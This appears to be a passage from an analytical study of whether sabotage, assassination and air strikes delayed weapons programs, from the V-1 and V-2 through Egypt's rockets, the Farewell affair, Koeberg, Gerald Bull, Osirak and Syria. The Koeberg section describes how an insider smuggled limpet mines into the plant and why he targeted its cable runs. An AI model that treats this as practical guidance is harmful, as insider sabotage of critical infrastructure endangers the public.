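Before the invasion of France, the Allies mainly targeted the V-1's launching ramps, known as ski sites. The Germans finished 22 and worked on 74 more. Between December 1943 and June 1944, the Allies flew more than 25,000 sorties against V-weapon targets and lost 154 aircraft and 771 men. By May they had ruined most of the ski sites. But the Germans had begun building simpler ramps by February that were easier to hide, and they fired most of their V-1s from those.

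The Allies also bombed the ski sites inefficiently. American tests on replicas in Florida found that fighter-bombers at treetop height did as much damage as heavy bombers, at lower cost and risk. When four P-47 fighters tried this in France, each with about a ton of bombs, three of them did damage that would take an estimated two months to repair. The whole campaign had scored 107 hits that severe by early May. Dividing the tonnage dropped on flying-bomb targets before the invasion by that number gives about 220 tons per hit. The trial was very small, and the British air commander, Trafford Leigh-Mallory, feared that German guns would cause heavier losses in low attacks than the tests implied. But RAF Bomber Command flew nearly a sixth of the campaign's sorties without scoring a single hit that severe.

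ibiblio's *Analysis of Anglo-American Air Effort against Suspected Flying-Bomb and Rocket Targets*, an appendix to the British official history, gives the tonnage to September 1, 1944. The total is about 118,000 tons, five-sixths of it on flying-bomb targets. Some 70 percent fell after June 12, 1944, and the first V-1s hit London that night. Those bombs could not delay the start of an offensive that had already begun, and they did not slow it either. In July and August the Allies used about a fifth of their heavy bomber strength on V-weapon targets, yet in mid-August the Germans were launching as many V-1s a day as in June. The launches fell off when Allied armies overran the sites.

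General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, gave the campaign priority largely for political reasons, to show Londoners that someone was trying to stop the attacks. The bombing killed about 3,600 French civilians.

The Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that bombing before the invasion delayed the V-1 by three to four months and had little effect on the V-2. Gruen doubts that the bombing caused any delay. The Germans had some V-1s and undamaged ramps by April 1944, and he thinks Hitler probably held them back to open with one massive blow. The two views are partly compatible, because Hitler might have had enough ramps for that blow sooner if the ski sites had not been damaged.

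### What the V-weapons cost Germany

Neufeld puts the cost of the V-2 program at around 2 billion marks. Air Chief Marshal Roderic Hill, who commanded Britain's air defenses, wrote in a despatch printed in The Gazette that one V-2 took as much productive effort as 20 V-1s, or six or seven fighters, though it carried about as much explosive as one V-1. The Strategic Bombing Survey, as cited in a second account on Weapons and Warfare, estimated that V-weapon production in 1944 and 1945 used resources equivalent to 24,000 fighters. Hill's rates give a roughly similar total of 28,000 fighters for the approximately 3,200 V-2s and 22,400 V-1s that Germany launched, with the V-1s accounting for about a quarter.

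In November 1944 the British Air Ministry concluded that the flying-bomb campaign had cost the Allies nearly four times as much as Germany, roughly 48 million pounds against 13 million. The Allied total included property damage, lost production, air defense and the bombing of the sites, while the German total covered making and firing the weapon.

That comparison measures the V-1's cost-effectiveness as a weapon. It cannot show whether bombing the program was worthwhile, because it combines the harm the V-1 did and the cost of fighting it into a single total. If the Allies had bombed less and the V-1s had done more damage as a result, the ratio could have been the same.

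### Ratios for the raid and the campaign

Most of the cost of the Peenemünde raid was the loss of 40 bombers and their crews. A German defense of the rocket, quoted by ckalitin (2026), values a lost bomber and its trained crew at 30 rockets of 38,000 marks each, or 1.14 million marks. At that value, the 40 bombers cost 46 million marks, or about 50 million with bombs and fuel. This estimate is probably high, because the German writer wanted bombers to look expensive. An American heavy bomber without its crew cost a little over 200,000 dollars, or about 500,000 marks at the official exchange rate.

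No source gives the repair cost. The replacement ratio would be below 1 only if repairing the housing and workshops cost more than 50 million marks, or at least 17,000 marks for each resident bombed out. Even half that seems too high, so the ratio was probably above 1. Counting the Peenemünde production plant, on which the army had planned to spend hundreds of millions, would bring the ratio below 1. But the Germans abandoned that plant almost undamaged, so its loss counts as part of their reaction rather than as bomb damage.

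The delay ratio depends on how fast Germany was spending. If it spent the 2 billion marks evenly from the opening of Peenemünde in May 1937 to the last launches in March 1945, the rate was about 21 million a month. If it spent half of the money after the raid, which is more likely for a program entering mass production, the rate after the raid was about 53 million a month.

| Delay to the V-2 | Delay ratio at 21 million marks a month | Delay ratio at 53 million marks a month |
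|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 months | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 6 months | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At the higher rate, which fits 1943 and 1944 better, even a one-month delay slightly favored the attackers, unlike the heavy-water campaign.

A similar estimate is possible for the bombing of the V-1 sites before the invasion. If each of the 154 aircraft the Allies lost was worth four fighters, which is a generous estimate, the losses equaled about 600 fighters. The V-1's share of German production was worth perhaps 470 fighters a month, or about 1,400 over a three-month delay. The ratio of Allied losses to German production is then about 0.4, but including the bombs and fuel for 25,000 sorties could bring it near 1. Germany also kept making V-1s while it lacked ramps to fire them from, so much of the money it spent during the delay was not wasted. The ratio cannot be calculated for the bombing after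 June 12, because there is no delay to divide by.

Delay mattered more here than in most programs because the Allied advance would end the bombardment regardless of when it began, so a later start meant a shorter bombardment. At the V-2's average rate of fire, a two-month delay meant about 1,000 fewer rockets. Each rocket killed one or two people on average, so the raid may have saved around 1,500 lives, unless the Germans would have fired the same stock more slowly had they started earlier. The raid itself killed nearly 1,000 people that night, most of them forced laborers or Allied airmen, not counting the later deaths in the tunnels.

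The delay ratio also rests on the assumption that the attacker gains when the target wastes money, but Germany was already wasting money on the V-2. Neufeld thinks Germany would have done better to build conventional aircraft. If the raid had persuaded Hitler to cancel the rocket, Allied bombers might have faced thousands more German fighters.

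## Threats to scientists, faulty parts and bombs at building sites, 1962 to 1990

In the early 1960s, some engineers who had built rockets for Germany became targets again while building them for Egypt. Israel could hardly bomb a factory near Cairo without starting a war, so its agents threatened the engineers and mailed them bombs. Over the next three decades, other attackers secretly supplied faulty parts to a rival's buyers, burned the cables of an unfinished power station and shot a gun designer outside his apartment.

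These attacks cost far less than fleets of bombers, but their effects are harder to judge. Much of the evidence comes from former agents and officials describing their own work years later. The evidence that an attack caused a delay is strong if the target's side confirmed the damage and a delay clearly resulted. It is partial if the attack certainly happened but other causes could explain the delay, and weak if it depends on the attackers' word.

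### German engineers in Egypt

Egypt test-fired its new rockets in July 1962 and paraded them through Cairo two days later. President Gamal Abdel Nasser said they could reach any target south of Beirut, an area that included all of Israel. He wanted Egypt to build its own rockets because buying them from either side in the Cold War would have compromised the country's neutrality. The leading designers, including Wolfgang Pilz and Paul Goercke, were Germans who worked at a site called Factory 333. Hans Kleinwächter developed guidance equipment at a laboratory in Germany, and Heinz Krug ran a Munich company that bought parts.

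The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, began its campaign that summer. Krug vanished in September, and according to later Israeli accounts, agents abducted and killed him. In November a letter bomb maimed Pilz's secretary, and a parcel bomb killed five Egyptians at Factory 333. Kleinwächter survived a shooting in February 1963. In March, Swiss police arrested an Israeli agent and Otto Joklik for threatening Goercke's daughter. Joklik, an Austrian, had worked on the project before changing sides, and had alarmed the Israelis by telling them that Egypt meant to arm the rockets with radioactive waste.

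The arrests embarrassed Israel while it was quietly getting weapons from West Germany. David Ben-Gurion, the prime minister, demanded the resignation of the Mossad's chief, Isser Harel. The violence then largely stopped, though most of the senior engineers were still working for Egypt.

Israel then relied on diplomacy. West Germany's parliament considered a law to keep citizens from building weapons abroad but never passed one. Officials and companies instead offered the engineers jobs at home. Some accounts say the Germans had left Egypt by the end of 1963, while others say Pilz and several colleagues stayed until 1965. Egypt never put the rockets into service, and in 1973 it received Scud missiles from the Soviet Union.

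Egypt's rockets could fly, but it had no guidance system that could steer one to a city. Until it had one, losing the people who built engines and airframes did little to set the program back. Similarly, a finished factory at Peenemünde would only have produced defective V-2s sooner. Harel's successor, Meir Amit, thought the Mossad had exaggerated the danger.

The guidance problem was probably the main reason for the program's collapse, and the job offers probably mattered more than the bombs. In seven months of violence, the Mossad removed one important man, a buyer of parts. But the violence may have had indirect effects. The Swiss arrests made the engineers a public scandal in West Germany, which gave the government a reason to act. Fear may also have kept guidance specialists from joining, in which case the Mossad partly caused the program's technical failure. Nobody has found a way to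 separate these effects. There is partial evidence that outside pressure hastened the end, but only weak evidence that violence alone did.

### Faulty technology for Soviet buyers

In the 1970s the Soviet Union ran a large operation to steal or covertly buy Western technology. A branch of the KGB, its intelligence service, collected the goods through a network known as Line X. In 1981 French intelligence recruited Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated what Line X brought in. Vetrov, whom the French called Farewell, handed over about 4,000 documents, which France passed to the United States. The documents named more than 200 Line X officers and listed what the Soviets still wanted.

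In January 1982, according to his account in *The Farewell Dossier*, Gus Weiss, an economic official on the US National Security Council, proposed to the CIA's director, William Casey, that the agency itself supply the items on the list. They would look genuine on arrival and fail later. Weiss believed the plan would work even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then distrust everything Line X had collected.

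Weiss claims that altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went onto a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. He gives no dates, quantities or lengths of delay. The CIA published his article in its own journal, so the plan probably existed, but Weiss was judging an operation he had devised.

Weiss writes that the Soviets never detected the program, but Thomas Reed, another participant who served with him on the National Security Council, wrote in a 2004 memoir that they eventually realized they had been stealing bogus technology and could no longer trust any of it. According to The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*, Reed called that suspicion the "intended endgame". If Weiss is right, the Soviets had no reason to distrust their other purchases, and the harm was limited to the parts that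 failed.

Weiss puts the Soviet lag in electronics at more than a decade in the 1970s and quotes a Soviet science adviser who in 1994 put it at 15 years. Export controls and weak Soviet industry could account for any widening, so these figures do not show whether sabotage caused delays.

The United States and its allies also used Vetrov's documents to expel or expose about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. Weiss says this broke the Line X network in Europe. It is the best-supported result of the affair, but it also closed the channel through which faulty parts could reach Soviet factories. The evidence that the parts delayed any program is weak.

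### The Siberian pipeline explosion

The best-known story about the plan comes from Thomas Reed's memoir. The United States was trying to stop Western Europe from buying Soviet gas, and the Soviets wanted software to run the pumps, turbines and valves of their pipelines. Reed wrote that the CIA let them obtain a version that worked for a while, then changed pump speeds and valve settings until the pressure burst the welds. He said this caused "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space" in the summer of 1982.

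Vasily Pchelintsev, who had headed the KGB office in the Siberian region where the explosion probably took place, called the story rubbish. In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, he recalled only one gas explosion in the region that year, which happened in April about 50 kilometers from Tobolsk. A government commission blamed the builders, who had laid the pipe through a marsh without weights to hold it down or a bend to let it expand. The pipe floated to the surface and expanded on a warm day, then shrank and snapped in the cold that night. The fire spread to a second pipeline 12 meters away. Nobody was hurt, and crews replaced the damaged sections in a day.

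Pchelintsev had his own reasons to deny that the CIA had fooled the KGB. But there are other grounds for doubt:

- Weiss, who devised the plan, mentions turbines on a pipeline but neither rigged software nor an explosion.
- Weiss proposed the plan in January 1982. The CIA would have had to alter the software, let the Soviets steal it, and wait for them to install it and for the fault to appear, all by that summer.
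- The pipeline that was to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe did not open until 1984, and Pchelintsev said the damaged lines supplied the Russian city of Chelyabinsk.
- Declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage do not mention the attack, and experts thought it nearly impossible to hide such code in the simple software of 1982, according to Inside Story's review of a book by Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict.

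The evidence that the explosion was sabotage is weak. Even if the CIA caused the fire that Pchelintsev described, the fire left one city without gas for a day. The story suggests a far larger effect because Reed described the size of the blast and the damage to the Soviet economy, but not how long anything stopped working.

### The bombs at Koeberg

On December 18 and 19, 1982, four small bombs exploded at Koeberg, a nuclear power station that the South African government was building near Cape Town. The African National Congress (ANC), the banned movement fighting white minority rule, had planned the attack. Koeberg was a civil plant, and the ANC was a domestic opposition movement rather than a rival state.

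The ANC suspected that Koeberg would make plutonium for bombs, but the plant was under international safeguards, and South Africa used highly enriched uranium from elsewhere for its weapons. Jo-Ansie van Wyk (2015), in *Nuclear terrorism in Africa*, notes that the country completed its first nuclear device in 1978 and a device that aircraft could deliver in 1982. The bombing therefore delayed electricity, but there is no sign that it delayed a weapon.

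The bomber was Rodney Wilkinson, a former national fencing champion who had deserted from the army. He took a job at the construction site in 1978 because his commune had run out of money. After 18 months he stole building plans, and he and his girlfriend, Heather Gray, took them to the ANC in Zimbabwe. The ANC had Soviet and Western scientists check the plans and then asked Wilkinson to carry out the attack himself. In July 1982 he found work at Koeberg again, mapping pipes and valves.

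Wilkinson brought in four limpet mines (magnetic bombs) one at a time in a hidden compartment of his car. He had to change clothes at an airlock to enter the clean area around the reactors, so he pushed the mines through plastic covers in the pipe tunnels and collected them on the other side. *How we blew up Koeberg (… and escaped on a bicycle)* (Beresford, 1995), the first public account, explains the choice of targets. The reactor heads were symbolic, since each was 110 tons of steel and a small mine could do little damage to it. The mines on the electric cables under the control rooms were meant to destroy them. Wilkinson set the timers for a Saturday, when those areas would be empty, and nobody was hurt.

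In *Excerpts from a Conversation with Renfrew Christie and Rodney Wilkinson* (2024), Wilkinson said that the two mines among the cables did the serious damage, because fire spread along the cables in both directions. The whole plant depended on those cables, and someone with the building plans and a pass could reach them.

#### How long the delay was

Estimates of the delay grew over time. Within days of the bombing, US intelligence expected repairs to take three to six months. Van Wyk cites a South African newspaper that estimated up to ten months that same week. The usual figure today is 18 months.

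According to Anna-Mart van Wyk's *Koeberg Controversies*, the first reactor went online in July 1984 and the second in November 1985. July 1984 was almost 19 months after the bombing, so the 18-month figure may be the time from the explosions to the start of the first reactor. It would equal the program delay only if the reactor had been ready to run in December 1982.

Beresford's claim that the plant was days from starting seems unlikely, because workers had not yet loaded the fuel and new reactors need months of testing after that. The energy minister said that week that about 450 people were still working in the first reactor's containment building and 4,400 on the second's. If the first reactor had needed another six months anyway, the bombing delayed it by about a year. The evidence for a delay of many months is strong, though the exact length is uncertain.

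#### What the damage cost

Repairs are usually said to have cost 450 to 500 million rand, at a time when a rand was worth roughly a dollar. Jo-Ansie van Wyk traces that figure to a newspaper story printed five days after the bombing, and six weeks later another newspaper reported that nobody had yet assessed the damage. Renfrew Christie, who went to prison for spying on South Africa's nuclear program for the ANC, recalled in his 2023 conversation with Wilkinson that auditors later forced the publication of a total, 519 million rand. The Center for Public Integrity's *South African who attacked a nuclear plant is a hero* also gives 519 million, but in dollars.

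These totals may cover more than repairs, because the owner of a nearly finished power station pays interest and wages every month it stands idle. Beresford puts the cost of the whole affair at half a billion rand, without separating damage from delay.

The attack cost very little. The only payment Wilkinson mentions is 1,500 pounds, which an ANC official in London offered him afterwards if he would disappear. He asked for 150 pounds a month and more work instead. Suppose, generously, that the mines, the travel, the checking of the plans and everything else came to 100,000 rand:

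- replacement ratio, if repairs cost 500 million rand = 0.1 ÷ 500 = 0.0002
- replacement ratio, if only a tenth of that was for repairs = 0.1 ÷ 50 = 0.002

Rebuilding cost hundreds or thousands of times as much as the attack, and no plausible correction to the figures would make the two costs nearly equal. The contractor had even paid Wilkinson a salary while he prepared the attack. But this comparison leaves out retaliation. Van Wyk writes that the government responded in part with more raids into neighboring countries it suspected of sheltering its opponents.

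### Gerald Bull and Iraq's long-range gun

Gerald Bull was a Canadian engineer who believed that a big enough gun could put satellites into orbit. In the 1960s he used converted naval guns to fire instruments to the edge of space and beyond. In 1988 Iraq hired him to build Project Babylon, a gun with a barrel about 150 meters long and a bore of one meter. His team test-fired a smaller version in 1989.

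On March 22, 1990, someone shot Bull dead outside his apartment in Brussels. Nobody has stood trial for the killing. Many writers suspect Israel, but no government has admitted responsibility. About three weeks later, British customs officers seized eight huge steel sections of the barrel bound for Iraq. Other European countries stopped more parts. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, the United Nations banned nearly all trade with Iraq. After the war of 1991, UN inspectors oversaw the destruction of the smaller gun and the pieces of the larger one.

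Iraq never finished the gun, and Babylon looks like the clearest case of a program that ended because one person died. Bull had the idea, sold it to Iraq and ran the company that designed it. No other country was building anything similar, so Iraq could not easily hire a replacement.

But the evidence that Bull's killing ended the program is partial. For about three weeks his death was the only obstacle. Then customs seizures left the project short of parts, and from August an embargo meant it could not legally buy more. The seizures and the embargo would probably have stopped the gun even if Bull had lived. His colleagues had the drawings and a smaller gun that worked, so they might have completed it without him if customs had let the tubes through.

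The gun may not have been enough of a threat to justify killing Bull, since it could not move or turn and aircraft could have destroyed it easily once it fired. He was also advising Iraq on its missiles, and some writers think this work was the reason for his murder. Iraq had many other people working on missiles, and in early 1991 it fired about 40 missiles at Israel.

### Insiders and irreplaceable people

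The ANC chose Wilkinson over a trained guerrilla because he could get to the cables. Mac Maharaj, the ANC official who suggested this, told the Center for Public Integrity that a small rocket would have done very little damage. Earlier that year, an activist had fired five rocket-propelled grenades at an unfinished French reactor, and the two that hit it caused minor damage.

Koeberg's managers had expected an attack. In Mail & Guardian's *Hiccups in the holy of holies* (1995), a senior executive says they had even picked December 16, 1982, as the likely date. Wilkinson missed that date by a day. The managers had employed him twice without ever checking his background. He once smuggled in a bottle of vodka to test the security, and a guard caught him drunk with it near the main control room but let him off with a warning.

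An insider attack is cheap but hard to arrange, and the one at Koeberg could easily have failed, which its tiny replacement ratio does not reflect. Wilkinson approached the ANC himself, and the ANC could not have produced a similar insider at another plant on demand. More than four years passed between his first job at the plant and the explosions. A month before the attack, his employer told him that he was being laid off, then changed its mind.

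The American plan also depended on an insider. Vetrov killed a fellow KGB officer in a Moscow park at about the time Weiss met Casey, and the investigation exposed him as a spy. The Soviets executed him in 1983. The CIA could still use the shopping list he supplied, but it had lost the person best placed to report which faulty parts the Soviets had accepted.

Few programs depend on one person as much as Babylon depended on Bull. The raid on Peenemünde killed Walter Thiel, who led the work on the V-2's engine, but the Germans still brought the rocket into service. Egypt's program was more fragile because its experts were foreigners who could go home, and a job offer could remove them as effectively as a bomb. Iran's nuclear program, whose scientists became targets two decades after Bull's death, employed Iranians and trained more of them.

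## Air strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

Israel first tried to stop Iraq's nuclear program with bombings in Europe, threats to suppliers and the killing of scientists, as it had done against Egypt's rocket program, but the Iraqi project continued. On June 7, 1981, Israeli fighters destroyed the unfinished Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Later evidence suggests that Osirak was poorly suited to making a bomb and that its loss pushed Iraq into a secret and much more serious effort, although many officials came to see the raid as proof that one air strike can stop a nuclear program. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria, and the Syrian program seems to have ended there.

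### What Osirak could do

Iraq first asked France for a graphite-moderated reactor, which would have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. France refused, but in 1975 agreed to sell a research reactor whose core sat in a pool of ordinary water. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase the first actual step toward an Arab atomic weapon. Italy sold Iraq "hot cells", shielded rooms in which chemists can separate plutonium from irradiated uranium.

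Osirak's fuel was 93 percent uranium-235 and contained very little uranium-238, the common kind that turns into plutonium, so Iraq would have had to place extra uranium in or around the core. Ordinary water also absorbs neutrons, which leaves fewer to make plutonium. Governments disagreed widely about how much the reactor could yield:

| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
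| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

Reiter gives five kilograms as the amount of plutonium needed for the most sophisticated bomb design, and Iraq might have needed more. The CIA thought that a blanket of uranium around the reactor core could raise plutonium output to 10 kilograms a year, but that Iraq could hardly build one unnoticed. Shortly after the raid, the US Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

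Evading them would have been difficult. French technicians were to work at the reactor until 1989 and file daily reports. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would have come every two to four weeks, and cameras would probably have monitored the pool between visits. Reiter reports that making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of meter-long radioactive rods in and out of the pool. It would also have used up extra fuel, which only France supplied. A document quoted in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes further French precautions, such as sending one shipment at a time and irradiating the fuel beforehand so that it was "not usable as a weapons material".

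Critics of the inspections pointed out that Iraq had shut the inspectors out for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid on the site. But some French technicians stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. A better objection is that the arrangement depended on France, whose companies had money at stake and whose technicians were due to leave in 1989.

### The sabotage in France

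On April 6, 1979, explosions hit a warehouse in La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French Mediterranean coast, where the reactor's core was waiting for shipment. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* attributes the attack to Israel and says it failed, but that destroying the core would have delayed the reactor by years. Reiter says the explosions damaged the cores of both the main reactor and a small training reactor. He places the attack near Toulouse, probably meaning Toulon, which is next to La Seyne.

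Neither source gives the length of the delay, and there may have been none. Zeidel's *Osirak* reports that construction near Baghdad had begun only in the late 1970s and that the reactor was due for completion in late 1981. A reactor does not need its core until the building around it is nearly finished, so the French probably had many months to repair the damage without delaying the reactor.

Even a short delay could have helped Israel, though. Prime Minister Menachem Begin wanted to bomb Osirak before it started up, because bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material. If the sabotage kept the reactor from starting before June 1981, it made the raid possible.

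Attackers also bombed the offices of Italian and French suppliers, and three scientists working on the reactor project were murdered. The Arms Control Association concludes that the killings had no material effect on the project.

### The raid and its reputation

In October 1980, Begin's cabinet debated attacking the reactor in Iraq. The deputy prime minister and the head of military intelligence were among those who doubted that Iraq could build a bomb or that a strike would succeed, but Begin overruled them. In June 1981, eight F-16s dropped their bombs in less than two minutes and all returned safely. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to an article by Jeffrey Fields for the University of Southern California's Dornsife college.

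Governments condemned the attack almost unanimously, but its reputation improved after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and a US-led coalition went to war to drive it out. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during that war, thanked the Israeli pilots for making the coalition's job easier. In 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, gave the high estimate of the delay, saying the raid had set Iraq back by as much as 15 years. Ephraim Kam, an Israeli strategic analyst quoted by Israel National News, thought that without the raid Iraq would probably have had a nuclear weapon before it invaded Kuwait.

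### How Iraq reacted

After the American invasion of 2003, Iraqi scientists could speak and publish more freely, and two scholars used their accounts to reassess the 1981 raid. Reiter (2005) argued that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium, that inspectors or the French would probably have noticed an attempt, and that France would then have cut off the fuel. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed several of the scientists, and her *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concludes that the raid triggered a covert weapons program "that did not previously exist" but forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route.

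Before the 1981 raid, Saddam had told aides that he needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel, but he had not given Iraq's scientists the organization or steady direction to build them. He had also imprisoned two of the best, including Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist.

In September 1981, three months after the raid, Saddam brought Jafar back to work on a bomb and later put him in charge. That month, according to a 2010 article by Braut-Hegghammer quoted in the New Statesman, Iraq set up a secret weapons program with its own staff, ample money and a clear mandate. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their buildings, and to give them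 walls that would blow out in an explosion and leave the frame standing.

Iraq now aimed for enriched uranium, which can be made without a reactor. It worked on centrifuges and on electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. It bought centrifuge technology from West Germany and an electromagnetic plant from Yugoslavia. Its uranium came from its own mines and from Brazil, Portugal and Niger. French technicians were no longer there to observe the work.

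The scientists' testimony has its own bias, because people who worked on a weapons program have reason to say that Israel provoked it. Imad Khadduri, one of the scientists, claimed that no weapons effort had existed before the raid. Reiter thinks this is probably an overstatement, and reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. Saddam clearly wanted a bomb before 1981, so he might have started a serious secret program later even without the raid.

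### Where the staff and budget figures come from

Writers often illustrate the reaction by saying that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Reiter gives these figures, citing Jafar's memoir and a live television interview with Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who had defected, in CNN's *National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker* (2003). The figures match those in the interview.

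Hamza said that the number of scientists and technologists grew from 400 to 7,000. In the rough transcript, the $400 million seems to be what Iraq had already invested in the French reactor and the accompanying Italian plants, not a budget. The $10 billion was the investment in the secret program that followed. The 25-fold increase from the first figure to the second therefore compares the price of one set of buildings with the cost of a whole program over an unstated number of years.

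Hamza is also a doubtful witness. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who defected in 1995, called him a professional liar. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had once written an article with Hamza, decided that Hamza had begun to exaggerate. Two former senior US officials defended him. Hamza gave the interview six weeks before the American invasion and used it to argue for removing Saddam, so he had a reason to make the program sound large.

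Other accounts of the growth are vaguer. The journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi*, puts the later staff at 5,000, and the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a tenfold increase in scientists and money. The program probably did grow to several thousand people. The dollar figures are too weak to show how much faster Iraq was spending.

### How much delay the raid caused

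The loss of the Osirak reactor was permanent. France declined to rebuild it, though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay. It is harder to work out how long the strike delayed Iraq's nuclear program.

By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar estimated that year that Iraq would have enough enriched uranium for one bomb after the centrifuges were ready in 1993 or 1994. Albright later estimated enough for two bombs by 1995. Without the raid, and assuming that Osirak had started on time at the end of 1981, the date for the first bomb's worth of material depends on what one believes about the reactor:

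- If it made 8 kilograms of plutonium a year and nobody noticed, Iraq would have had enough by about 1983. The raid then cost it ten years or more, which is close to Barak's figure.
- If it made only 1 kilogram a year and nobody noticed, Iraq would have had enough around 1987, and the raid cost it at least six years.
- If the Congressional Research Service was right, the date falls between about 1992 and 2012. The raid then delayed Iraq by three years at most, and may have sped it up by well over a decade.
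- If the French or the inspectors noticed, Osirak would have produced no bomb, and the raid sped Iraq up unless Saddam would have begun enriching uranium in secret just as early.

Even the CIA's figure is consistent with a delay of several years, so the reactor's low yield does not settle whether the strike delayed Iraq's program. That depends much more on whether Iraq could have hidden what it was doing, which seems unlikely while the French were there.

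These dates are for fissile material, not a finished weapon. By 1991 Iraqi scientists had not fully worked out the explosive lenses that squeeze the core, the device that releases the first neutrons, or how to turn enriched uranium into bomb parts. A plutonium bomb would have raised most of the same problems, and before the raid Iraq had far fewer people to solve them. Kam's claim that Iraq would have had a weapon before it invaded Kuwait is therefore doubtful, even if Osirak had worked as Israel feared.

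Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defense of the raid the best argued. Tamsett points out that the program the raid supposedly accelerated had not produced a bomb ten years later. He argues that the raid forced Iraq to abandon plutonium for enrichment, which it never mastered. Without the raid, Iraq might have had a plutonium route to a bomb as well. Arquilla's *An Ounce of (Virtual) Prevention?* also credits the raid, because the rebuilt program moved too slowly to give Saddam a nuclear deterrent in 1991.

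Tamsett assumed that Osirak could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli estimate, but his argument about a second route does not depend on that number. If Iraq wanted Osirak for know-how, as the Belfer Center brief reports, it could later have used what it learned in a better reactor that was not under inspection. Iraq did begin planning a secret reactor, Project 182, in 1985, but dropped it around 1988 without getting past theoretical studies. Reiter answers that Iraq probably started Project 182 only because it had lost Osirak, and that it planned to reuse pumps and other parts from the wreck. This plausibly explains the timing, but Project 182 may have failed partly because the raid had destroyed the reactor on which Iraqis were supposed to learn.

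The raid probably removed most of Iraq's chance of obtaining plutonium, but it also gave Saddam a reason to fund enrichment seriously, and the second effect seems larger. By 1990 Iraq had an organized program with a few thousand staff that was within a few years of producing enough enriched uranium for a first bomb. The program as it stood in 1981 lacked direction and had little prospect of getting that close by 1990. Nobody knows how much time the raid saved Iraq, because nobody knows when Saddam would otherwise have committed himself.

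### What the 1991 war and the inspectors did

The raid left the reactor's fuel intact. France had delivered about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1980. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash program to make a bomb from that uranium and other reactor fuel. The Gulf War interrupted the work in January 1991.

Coalition aircraft bombed the known nuclear sites, but the coalition knew little about the enrichment program and missed significant parts of it. IAEA inspectors arrived after Iraq's defeat with the authority to search, and Khadduri said they needed about a year to piece the program together. They then destroyed what the bombing had left and kept Iraq from rebuilding. The Arms Control Association concludes that only inspectors with the power to dismantle equipment removed the danger.

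In 1981 Israel destroyed a building that inspectors could visit, and Iraq used the ruins to persuade them that its nuclear work was over. In 1991 inspectors could go to sites Iraq had never declared and return to check them, while the embargo made it harder for Iraq to replace what they destroyed. But Iraq accepted these terms only because it had lost a war, which cost far more than a raid or a reactor. No single air strike could have imposed them.

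### Syria

Syria's reactor was in the eastern desert near Deir ez-Zor. North Korea had helped build it, and Syria had never told inspectors it existed. It was a graphite reactor, the kind France had refused to sell to Iraq, and was better suited than Osirak to making plutonium. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on September 6, 2007, before it began operating. Syria denied that it had been a reactor, cleared the wreckage and put up another building on the site. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

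Nobody has produced evidence that Syria built another reactor after the 2007 strike. That doesn't prove its program ended, since for most of the 1980s outsiders also thought that Iraq's weapons work had stopped. Still, Iraq reorganized its program within three months of the 1981 strike, and no similar reorganization has come to light in Syria.

Iraq and Syria both lost their outside suppliers, so that loss alone does not explain why only Iraq's program continued. Iraq turned to other countries and another technology, and it had physicists and engineers who could use what it bought. Syria had depended on North Korea for a complete reactor. The Arms Control Association concludes that bombing can end a program if the target lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, adds that dictators who rule weak states through personal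 power lack institutions that can manage a weapons program, even with heavy foreign help. She writes that any attempt by Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to revive his program would probably fail. Syria's lack of scientific capacity and effective institutions is the most convincing explanation, though two cases cannot prove it.

The two strikes had opposite effects on secrecy. Osirak was a declared reactor, and losing it freed Iraq from its French observers. The raid on Syria exposed a reactor that had been hidden. In 2008 the United States published photographs of the building and described North Korea's part in it, and inspectors began asking Syria about other sites, so a second attempt would have been much harder to conceal. Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018, which allowed Assad to deny there had been anything to avenge or replace.

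Money is a weaker explanation for why Syria did not rebuild. Syria was poorer than Iraq, and the cost of a second reactor may well have deterred Assad, although the cost of the first had not. Iraq expanded its program during an expensive war with Iran, so a government under financial strain can still find the money if it wants a bomb badly enough.

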